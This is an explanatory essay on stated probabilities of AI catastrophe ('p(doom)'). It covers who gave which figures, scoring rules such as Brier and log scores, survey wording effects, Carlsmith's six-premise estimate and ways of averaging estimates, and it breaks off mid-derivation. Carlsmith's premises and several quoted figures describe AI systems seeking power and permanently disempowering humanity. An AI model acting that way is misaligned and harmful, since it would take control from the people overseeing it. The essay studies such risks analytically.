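# Stated Probabilities of AI Catastrophe Without Forecasting Records

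## What p(doom) figures are and what a forecasting record is

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) or something comparably bad. Researchers, company heads and commentators give such figures in interviews and on social media, ranging from practically zero to above 99%. Few of them have a scored forecasting record, meaning a set of past probability forecasts that someone has graded against known outcomes by a fixed rule. A meteorologist who forecasts a 10% chance of rain can support that figure by showing how often it rained on earlier days with the same forecast. Nobody can do this for extinction, so the case for trusting a p(doom) figure has to rest on something else.

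### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of p(doom) dates from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler, commenting on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI, wondered why it "has apparently been so consistently overestimated". He meant the end of the world in general, and he suspected attention-seeking, since the astronomer Martin Rees had drawn attention by giving a probability of 0.5 in a book. The abbreviation circulated mostly among the forum's regulars and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, began to warn the public. That December the New York Times described p(doom) as a grim new metric that Silicon Valley was confronting.

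The term p(doom) reached the general news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, then wrote on X that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The post drew worldwide coverage, and the economist and columnist Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

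### What the speakers said

People who use the term p(doom) often have different events in mind. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as the Axios guide *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains (Scribner, 2026). The deadline and the condition vary too. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several readings, including the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence, given that someone does. The condition alone can double a figure. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, and sees no other route to disaster. She could truthfully give her p(doom) as 20%, if she assumes superintelligence is built, or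 as 10% (0.5 × 0.2), if she doesn't.

Of the famous figures, Hubinger's is the best specified in its original wording, because he named both an outcome and a deadline. But ">10%" is only a lower bound, so it fits a belief of 11% as well as one of 60%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then restated his deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

Hinton's "10% to 20%" has changed its meaning over time. In 2025 he gave it as the chance that "these things will take over" and called it a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. By October 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same range as his probability that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. A takeover need not kill anyone, so a person could reasonably give these two events very different probabilities.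 In a 2024 question-and-answer session, Hinton also said that his own independent impression was above 50%, and that he came down to 10–20% only after taking everything into account, including what other people think.

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable", but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford noted. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported more of the interview. In it, Hinton called an estimate of 1% silly and said he had once thought such a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. Since he rejects 1%, he does have a rough range in mind, whatever he thinks of the arithmetic behind it. It is doubtful, though, that he means the range as a forecast. He later told the Guardian, in an interview that Constantin summarised, that he was not predicting anything specific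 and wanted to point to a serious risk.

The probability attributed to Elon Musk came partly from his interviewer. According to the headline of IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026), he "accepts" a 20% chance of annihilation. The headline referred to an interview with the Economist, which 赵 described in *马斯克最新访谈*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. The magazine's editor asked Musk whether the chance of killer robots ending humanity was still between 10% and 20%. He did not dispute this range, but the headline gave only its upper end. When she then asked whether he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding and killing him, he said yes.

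Lists of p(doom) figures regularly put Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, at above 95%. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his request that people stop trading such numbers. When a commenter traced the habit to his essay "Death with Dignity", which discussed humanity's chances in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), Yudkowsky replied that the essay concerned changes in those odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". He is clearly pessimistic, but the percentage in the lists doesn't reflect how he prefers to express that pessimism.

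One person's probability can vary widely depending on which event it refers to. In an April 2023 essay, Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI systems on human feedback, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, about 20% to extinction as a result of building it, and about 20% to an AI takeover, with some overlap. Headline writers then reported a 50% chance of "doom".

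| Person | Figure | Date | Event named | Deadline | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | his own post, in Harford |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | 2025 | AI systems take over | none | his own words, in Fortune |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | perhaps ten years or fewer | BBC interview, in Harford and 凤凰网 |
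| Elon Musk | 10–20% | July 2026 | killer robots end humanity | none | the interviewer's words, which he did not dispute, in 赵 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% (elsewhere 10–25%) | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none | his own words to Axios; range in Scribner |
| Paul Christiano | about 50% | April 2023 | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | ten years after powerful AI | his own essay |
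| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and founder of AMI Labs | no number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | reported September 2026 | "doom", undefined | none | his own post, in Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | lists give above 95% | undated | extinction | none | compilers of lists; he objects to such figures in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* |

Most of these statements would be hard to grade. Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover extinction or a very bad decade. Christiano defined the event carefully, but his time period starts only when somebody builds powerful AI, and people could disagree for years about whether that had happened. Only Hubinger gives both a clear outcome and a calendar date, but he states the probability as an inequality rather than a single number.

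### What makes a record

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades studying expert prediction, found that many forecasters of politics and economics were also too vague to be held to account. Harford illustrates the point with an invented warning that the economy of Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis. The warning sounds authoritative, but it can never be proved wrong because it includes no definition of a crisis and no deadline. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then wait for the result.

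Once forecasters also state a probability, someone can score them, but the scorer has to fix the scoring rule in advance and count every forecast. According to Harford, Roger Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, did well in the early twentieth century by advertising his more successful predictions, although his method did not work especially well. A list of successes like that is not a forecasting record, because readers can't tell how many other predictions failed.

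Tetlock and his colleagues ran large forecasting tournaments of this kind in the 2010s and called the small group of top performers superforecasters. These were generalists whom the organisers selected for their accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, such as whether a government would fall before the end of the year. Some of them later estimated the risk of AI catastrophe in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but they had earned the title by answering the earlier questions.

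Scorers look for calibration, among other things, which means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. About a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should happen. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her colleague says "90%" on a quarter of the days and "10%" on the rest, and it rains on nine-tenths of the first group and one-tenth of the second. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts help people tell wet days from dry ones.

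The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, rewards both qualities:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the rainy town, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.09.

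The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened:

Logarithmic score = (1/N) × Σ ln(qᵢ)

where qᵢ equals pᵢ if the event happened and 1 − pᵢ if it did not. The score is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Saying 50% every time earns ln(0.5), about −0.693. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no number of later successes can repair it.

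Under both rules, a forecaster expects her best score when she announces the probability she believes, and a worse one if she shades it towards caution or drama. If she believes an event has probability b and announces p, she expects a squared gap of b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − b), so the expected gap is smallest when p = b. Under the logarithmic rule she maximises b ln(p) + (1 − b) ln(1 − p), which also gives p = b.

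Suppose two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, each forecast five questions that closed within a year. Ana hedges her forecasts, while Ben is nearly certain of all of his and gets one wrong.

| Question | Happened? | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | Squared gap: Ana | Squared gap: Ben | Log: Ana | Log: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank raises rates by June | yes | 60% | 98% | 0.1600 | 0.0004 | −0.511 | −0.020 |
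| Ruling party loses a by-election | no | 50% | 2% | 0.2500 | 0.0004 | −0.693 | −0.020 |
| Two countries sign a trade treaty | yes | 60% | 98% | 0.1600 | 0.0004 | −0.511 | −0.020 |
| Ceasefire lasts to December | no | 50% | 2% | 0.2500 | 0.0004 | −0.693 | −0.020 |
| Prime minister leaves office | yes | 50% | 2% | 0.2500 | 0.9604 | −0.693 | −3.912 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.214** | **0.192** | **−0.620** | **−0.799** |

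Ben has the better Brier score but the worse logarithmic score, and on the logarithmic score he also does worse than someone who had said 50% throughout. The two scores rank the forecasters differently only because of the forecast about the prime minister. Under the Brier rule, the penalty for a single mistake can't exceed 1 before averaging, whereas under the logarithmic rule it grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. Which of the two is the better forecaster depends partly on how heavily to penalize a confident error, and the scorer has to decide that before seeing the results.

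Five questions are far too few to show whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. Suppose someone gives 10% to each of five independent events, and none happens. If the true probability of each was 10%, there was a 59% chance that none would happen. If it was 20%, the chance was still 33%. The results therefore can't show whether the forecaster was exactly right or understated every risk by half. With a hundred such forecasts, the two cases would be easier to tell apart, because we would expect about 10 events, give or take 3, if the true probability was 10%, and about 20, give or take 4, if it was 20%.

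This is why a record cannot verify one isolated number. If a person gives an event a 10% chance and it does not occur, that outcome hardly favours her number over 20%, because it had a 90% chance if she was right and an 80% chance if the true probability was 20%. If the event did occur, that would not refute her either, since she gave it some chance. A long and good record is evidence about the forecaster, so it gives a listener some reason to take her next number seriously, especially when the new question resembles the old ones. Most people who state a p(doom) have no such record. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky complains that people demand such numbers from others even though most people lack the elementary calibration training needed to express them meaningfully.

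People who accept this still disagree about whether anyone should state p(doom) figures. Defenders say explicit numbers, even unscored ones, reveal disagreements that words like "probably" and "very unlikely" hide, because people mean different things by those words. Critics say the numbers are intuitions presented as measurements. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, implied this when he called Hinton's range "not grounded on science".

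## How people arrive at a figure

Speakers first settle on an event, a deadline and a condition, usually without saying so. Some then judge the whole question at once, while others compare AI with past cases, or break the route to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. Some of these methods let readers check much more of the reasoning than others, though none makes the result a measurement.

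### Choosing the event

People tend to repeat figures without their definitions. Dario Amodei's 25%, for instance, was his probability that things would go "really, really badly", and he did not mention extinction. If he thought extinction made up a fifth of those bad outcomes, his probability of extinction would be 5%.

His earlier range of 10–25% had already changed meaning in this way. He gave it in a 2023 podcast as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, includes it in a list introduced as individual estimates of extinction risk. The text after the list warns that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, but a reader who copies only the list will miss the warning.

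The same list gives Paul Christiano 46%, the unrounded form of his 50% for a messed-up future, while *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, a web page answering common questions, gives his 20% for extinction. The list puts Yann LeCun below 0.01%, but somebody else supplied that percentage after LeCun said he thought AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid.

### Judging the whole question at once

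Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% is an overall judgment. His own impression was higher, and he lowered it because of other people's opinions. He did not say whose opinions these were or how much weight he gave them, so nobody else can reproduce the figure. His remark that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate applies to his own figure too.

Someone who judges this way also has to turn a feeling into a percentage, and can do it badly. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) quotes an example from Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A New York Times podcast asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI causes human extinction. As Karger recalled it, she said she had to be an optimist and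 would lean towards lower risk, then gave a figure of about 15%, which most people would consider a high risk of death in other settings, such as flying.

Karger's institute tested how far such answers depend on the form of the question. It surveyed 912 college graduates, first asking for percentages. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause it. These medians lay between the answers of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts. The researchers then went back to the same sample, gave ten examples of known probabilities, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused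 by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

The follow-up changed both the format of the answer and the examples beside it, so it does not show which mattered more. The examples did have some effect. When the institute later removed the lowest ones, several respondents picked the lowest number still on offer. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated for small probabilities, or might just have wanted to say that the risk is very low. If they only meant "very low", we cannot learn much about their beliefs from either 2% or 1 in 30 million.

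Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the actual probability of about 1 in 50,000. But nobody can look up the probability of extinction to see which version of the survey came closer. By the time of the interview the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or AI experts. Both groups have probably thought about the question before, and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities, so it would be surprising if their estimates moved as far as the public's did.

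Wording affects specialists' answers as well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts wrote three versions of its extinction question and gave each respondent one.

| Event in the question | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | 5% | 16.2% |
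| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | none | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome | within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The inconsistency is between groups, since each respondent saw only one version of the question. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same pattern in the 1980s with much more ordinary events. A detailed story can seem more likely than the broader event that contains it, perhaps because the story is easier to picture.

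The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, though. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, according to the study's text as quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. People like round numbers, and many answer 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of a group answers 10% or more, even though the share giving such answers has risen by only about ten percentage points.

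AI Impacts separately asked researchers how good or bad the arrival of human-level AI would be, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, a smaller share than for any of the three versions above. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a forum discussion of the results, pointed out that the answers could still be consistent if some researchers think humanity's disempowerment might be good. The commenter also attributed part of the difference to the 100-year deadline, but found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

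In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many questions in the AI Impacts survey take the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk. AI Impacts has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 round reused nearly all of the earlier questions, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains. Keeping the wording fixed makes it easier to see whether opinion has moved between rounds, but it also preserves any slant in the original questions.

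### Comparing AI with past cases

People can estimate the risk of familiar dangers by counting past cases. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give the annual risk of death in the United States as 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. Such figures need a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one at hand. Mellers and colleagues point out that many important risks are unique and have no such class, perhaps because they have never occurred.

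An estimator can still look for looser analogies, but the estimate then depends mostly on which analogy they choose. They could group warnings about AI with past predictions that the world was about to end, all of which failed. Or they could count only warnings from leading scientists that an invention from their own field might wipe out humanity, in which case nuclear weapons may be the only earlier case.

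An old rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much this matters. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives the probability of its happening next time as:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With 200 failed prophecies and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/202, or about 0.5%. With nuclear weapons as the only case and no extinction so far, it gives 1/3. That figure comes mostly from the rule's starting value of 1/2, before any cases are counted, and not from the single case.

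Past survival is hard to interpret as evidence. If a prophecy of extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so every surviving species has a record without extinction, however lucky it has been. Near misses and smaller disasters are more informative because people survive to count them. But a forecaster still has to judge how often a small AI disaster would grow into a large one, and there is no frequency for that either.

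### Multiplying the steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is the best-known attempt to replace overall judgment with a more explicit method. Carlsmith set a deadline of 2070, divided the route to catastrophe into six premises, and gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true. The table paraphrases the premises, and its last two columns show how lowering or raising each probability alone by ten percentage points changes the final result.

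| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
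| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| **All six together** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Carlsmith's own probabilities give 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Changing any one of them by ten points doesn't move the result very far. But if all six shift ten points in the same direction, with the last capped at 100%, the result ranges from 1.6% to 12.7%, an eightfold difference. Such an error is quite realistic. Hardly anyone could say with confidence that premise 3 deserves 40% and not 50%, and a person who sets one premise too low may well set the others too low.

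The table also shows how the figure depends on what a person assumes. Someone who assumes that somebody will build such systems can drop premise 1, and the same beliefs about the other premises then give 7.9%.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, the figure that *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports, but he did not publish new probabilities for the six premises. Raising each by ten points would more than account for the increase, but so would raising only premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 60%, which gives 11.6%. The first change would reflect a general increase in worry, and the second a specific view about how hard it is to make AI safe and to stop it. A reader who wants to argue with the new estimate doesn't know which to address.

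Some critics think the method itself pushes estimates down. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver suggested about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall, and Trump won. One upset can't refute a 2% forecast, but 50% is too low for the later stages. A candidate who has already survived four stages has shown himself to be strong, so his chance at the fifth should be well above a half. People often forget to make this adjustment. Someone judging premise 5 in Carlsmith's list, for example, has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people have failed to prevent it.

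Reluctance to give high probabilities also lowers the total when a question is split into steps. Suppose a woman thinks some development is 90% likely, and a questionnaire splits it into three steps. To stay consistent, she would have to give each step about 96.5%. That sounds overconfident, so she says 80% three times and ends up with 51%. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same disaster, and each omission lowers the total.

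Defenders of the method can reply that an overall judgment depends on the same conditions but leaves them unstated. If the product looks too low, the estimator can look for the step she misjudged, or merge steps and see whether the answer changes. A little evidence suggests that the bias need not be large. For a 2022 essay contest on the probability of AI catastrophe, run by a philanthropy called the Future Fund, a health economist asked 42 readers of online AI-risk forums for their overall estimates and for their probabilities at each step of a chain adapted from Carlsmith's. The two approaches gave roughly the same answer. But the respondents could see the steps and the overall question in the same survey, so some may have made their answers match.

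The bias can also raise p(doom). *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes researchers who think that humanity would have to do better in several respects before its chance of survival rose noticeably above zero. If survival requires six separate successes and each has a 60% chance, its probability is less than 5%, and p(doom) is above 95%. The person who writes the list decides whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires every step to happen.

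### Adjusting and averaging

Many estimators adjust the result after multiplying their probabilities. In 2025 an author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, published a p(doom) of 3.38%. The author started with eleven claims, any one of which would rule out doom if true, such as that AI will stay near human intelligence or that researchers can solve the problem of controlling it. Multiplying the probabilities that each claim is false gave about 37.5%. This seemed far too high to the author, who cut it by more than a factor of ten because past predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters gave much lower figures, and well-informed people in AI companies and government did not seem alarmed.

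A year later the author's figure was 17.42%. The product of the steps had risen only to 42.22%. The author had dropped two of the three reasons for caution, deciding that past prophets of doom were the wrong reference class and that the insiders' calm had proved little. For the remaining one, the author replaced the earlier adjustment with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88%:

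0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

We can separate the two kinds of change by applying each year's adjustment to each year's product.

| Product of the steps | With the 2025 adjustment | With the 2026 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (2025) | 3.38% | 15.5% |
| 42.22% (2026) | about 4.1% | 17.42% |

The 4.1% assumes that the old adjustment would again have cut the odds by a factor of about 17. Depending on which change in the table is applied first, new beliefs about the steps account for only 0.7 to 1.9 points of the 14-point rise. The change of method accounts for the other 86% to 95% of the rise. Someone who saw only the two headline figures might conclude that a year of AI news had made the author five times as worried.

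The author acknowledged that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary. The author reported having given the superforecasters a weight of 80% a year earlier, which would make the new formula's result 9.1%. The average also combines answers to two different questions, because the superforecasters' 0.88% was for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while the author was estimating doom. These problems make it hard to justify reporting the result to two decimal places.

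The health economist's essay raises a different problem, which is how to combine many people's estimates. When he multiplied the typical answers to his questions, he got 18.7%. He then ran a simulation 5,000 times, each time picking one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplying the answers together. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. From these results he reported a headline figure of 1.6%.

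He got the figure by taking the geometric mean of the odds. This means converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. An ordinary average of the same simulation gives 9.6%.

Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a safe world, where the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, or a dangerous one, where it is 50%. The ordinary average of the two risks is about 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%. Only the ordinary average gives the actual chance of catastrophe here. The dangerous world contributes half of 50%, or 25%, and the safe world adds 0.05 percentage points.

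The geometric mean can be a reasonable way to combine two forecasters' answers to the same question, such as 0.1% and 50%. It is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to the difference between a very small probability and a moderately small one, and it has done well in some comparisons of ways to pool forecasts. But the economist described his runs as worlds that we might live in, and on that reading his simulation implies a probability of 9.6%, not 1.6%. His more modest claim still holds, since about half of the runs came out below 3%, which an average doesn't show.

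The random mixing also lowers the result. Suppose one respondent gives 20% at each of six steps and another gives 90%. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 0.006% and 53%, which average about 27%. If a computer shuffles their answers together, the average product drops to under 3%, because nearly every chain includes some of the first respondent's low numbers. People who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about the next, and shuffling removes that connection. When a reader asked about this, the economist recalculated with each respondent's answers kept together.

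| How the answers are combined | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All four figures come from the same 42 questionnaires. The highest is almost eleven times the lowest, although the respondents' beliefs about AI did not change.

The figure reported from a survey of researchers can depend on which average is used. AI Impacts respondents gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years. The mean was 14.4%, almost three times as high, because a minority gave very high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the 14.4%, while IFLScience reports the 5% and wrongly calls it the mean.

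### What the steps pin down

Despite this looseness, a chain of premises lets critics dispute individual premises. They can say little about a bare 10% except that it feels too high or too low. An engineer who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can object to the 40% in Carlsmith's premise 3, and anyone can calculate how much the total should fall if she is right. Lowering that premise to 10%, for instance, reduces the total to 1.3%. The forum author's arithmetic was just as useful to critics, because without it they could not have known that the increase came mostly from a new formula.

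Breaking an estimate into steps can also show where people disagree. In the economist's survey, the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least partly expert agreed with the others about most of the steps. They disagreed mainly about whether humanity could stop an AI that had begun to misbehave. The non-experts put the chance at about one in two, and the experts put it at roughly one in four. This difference accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates. The result is weak evidence about experts in general, because there were so few respondents and they labelled themselves, but it identifies a narrower question that people could investigate.

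Each premise's probability in Carlsmith's table, such as 40% or 65%, is still an overall judgment, about a smaller event, with the same uncertain wording and the same lack of past cases. Several reviewers of his report gave their own probabilities for his argument. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, gave more than 77%.

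## Why a catastrophe estimate is hard to score

David Thorstad's 0.00002% and Nate Soares's 77% can't both be close to the truth. If two forecasters disagreed that widely about the daily chance of rain, a week or two of weather would show which of them was wrong. But Carlsmith's argument has a single deadline, 2070. If that year ends without a catastrophe, the outcome will favour Thorstad by only about 4 to 1, because Soares left up to a 23% chance of no catastrophe. A catastrophe would favour Soares by millions to one, but there might be no survivors to score the forecasts.

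### One event and a distant deadline

A stated 30% chance of AI catastrophe is hard to score because neither outcome could refute it. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such estimates, known as p(doom), with John Graunt's 1662 calculation from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check Graunt's figure against the next year's records. The essay concludes that a p(doom) figure can't be wrong about the world and so gives us no information about it.

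The absence of a catastrophe can discredit a very high estimate, but it is much weaker evidence against a moderate one. Suppose one person gives a 99% chance of catastrophe within ten years and another gives 10%. Ten years without a catastrophe are 90 times as likely if the second person is right, and few people would go on listening to the first. If there is no catastrophe by September 2036, that outcome will have been only 1.1 times as likely under a rival's estimate of 1% as under Evan Hubinger's 10% (0.99 ÷ 0.90).

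Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%, and a listener starts out thinking both are equally likely to be right. Each year without a catastrophe gives the listener only a little more evidence for the lower estimate.

| Years without a catastrophe | Chance of this at 1% a year | Chance of this at 0.01% a year | Odds in favour of the lower figure | Listener's confidence in the lower figure |
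|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.99% | 1.01 to 1 | 50.2% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.9% | 1.10 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.0% | 2.7 to 1 | 73.0% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 97.0% | 19.8 to 1 | 95.2% |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, yet a first year without a catastrophe raises the listener's confidence in the lower one by only a quarter of a percentage point, and reaching 95% confidence takes about three centuries. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays the same every year. Someone who thinks the danger begins when a company builds superintelligence expects the years before that to be safe, so surviving them is no evidence against her estimate.

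Long deadlines cause a further problem because people can act on a forecast before it comes due. If governments heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the forecaster who gave the warning scores worse than one who dismissed the risk. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compared this with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact as if nobody would try to deflect the asteroid. With AI, the same companies build the dangerous systems and the safeguards, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean. Hardly any forecasters say which precautions they are assuming, though their estimates can't be graded fairly without that information.

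### No one left to grade it

People can grade a forecast of human extinction only if extinction has not happened, so a forecast of 0% will always get a perfect score, even if it was reckless. This problem does not apply to catastrophes that leave survivors. Some people would survive an AI takeover of the kind Geoffrey Hinton has described. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also included a question about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, which could leave billions of people able to grade the forecasts.

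Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers can score forecasts of distant outcomes sooner by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. But an AI catastrophe would still be rare and unlike past events.

### Forecasting rare events

Very low probabilities are hard to test even with a record of forecasts about ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine that forecaster A gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance, forecaster B gives it one in a million, and A has the better record. A might have earned that record by being slightly better on everyday questions while overstating rare risks by several orders of magnitude. Questions about rare events contribute so little to the total score that the overstatement would hardly show.

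To show how little, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two more forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%. F is the better forecaster by construction, but they say it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F scores better under the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score.

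The reason is that F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and then not by much. Call G's minimum ε, so ε = 0.01. When the true probability p is below ε, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all the questions, the difference is:

∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

The corresponding average for the logarithmic score is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Each forecaster's score varies a great deal from question to question, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1 under both rules. Detecting the average difference through this noise takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives their two figures. These are only orders of magnitude, and including the constants they leave out gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

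But they also assume that F and G forecast different sets of events. In that case, F's luck on ordinary questions can easily outweigh the small advantage on rare ones. In a forecasting tournament, everybody can answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical forecasts on 99 questions out of 100, so their scores could differ only on the remaining one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, so the following calculation is not theirs.

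Let D be the amount by which F beats G on one question. The average of D is the same as before, but its variance is far smaller, because D is zero whenever they agree. Under the Brier rule, most of the variance comes from cases in which the unlikely event happens. This has probability p, and G then gains about 2(ε − p) on F. The average of D² is therefore roughly:

∫₀^ε 4p(ε − p)² dp = ε⁴/3
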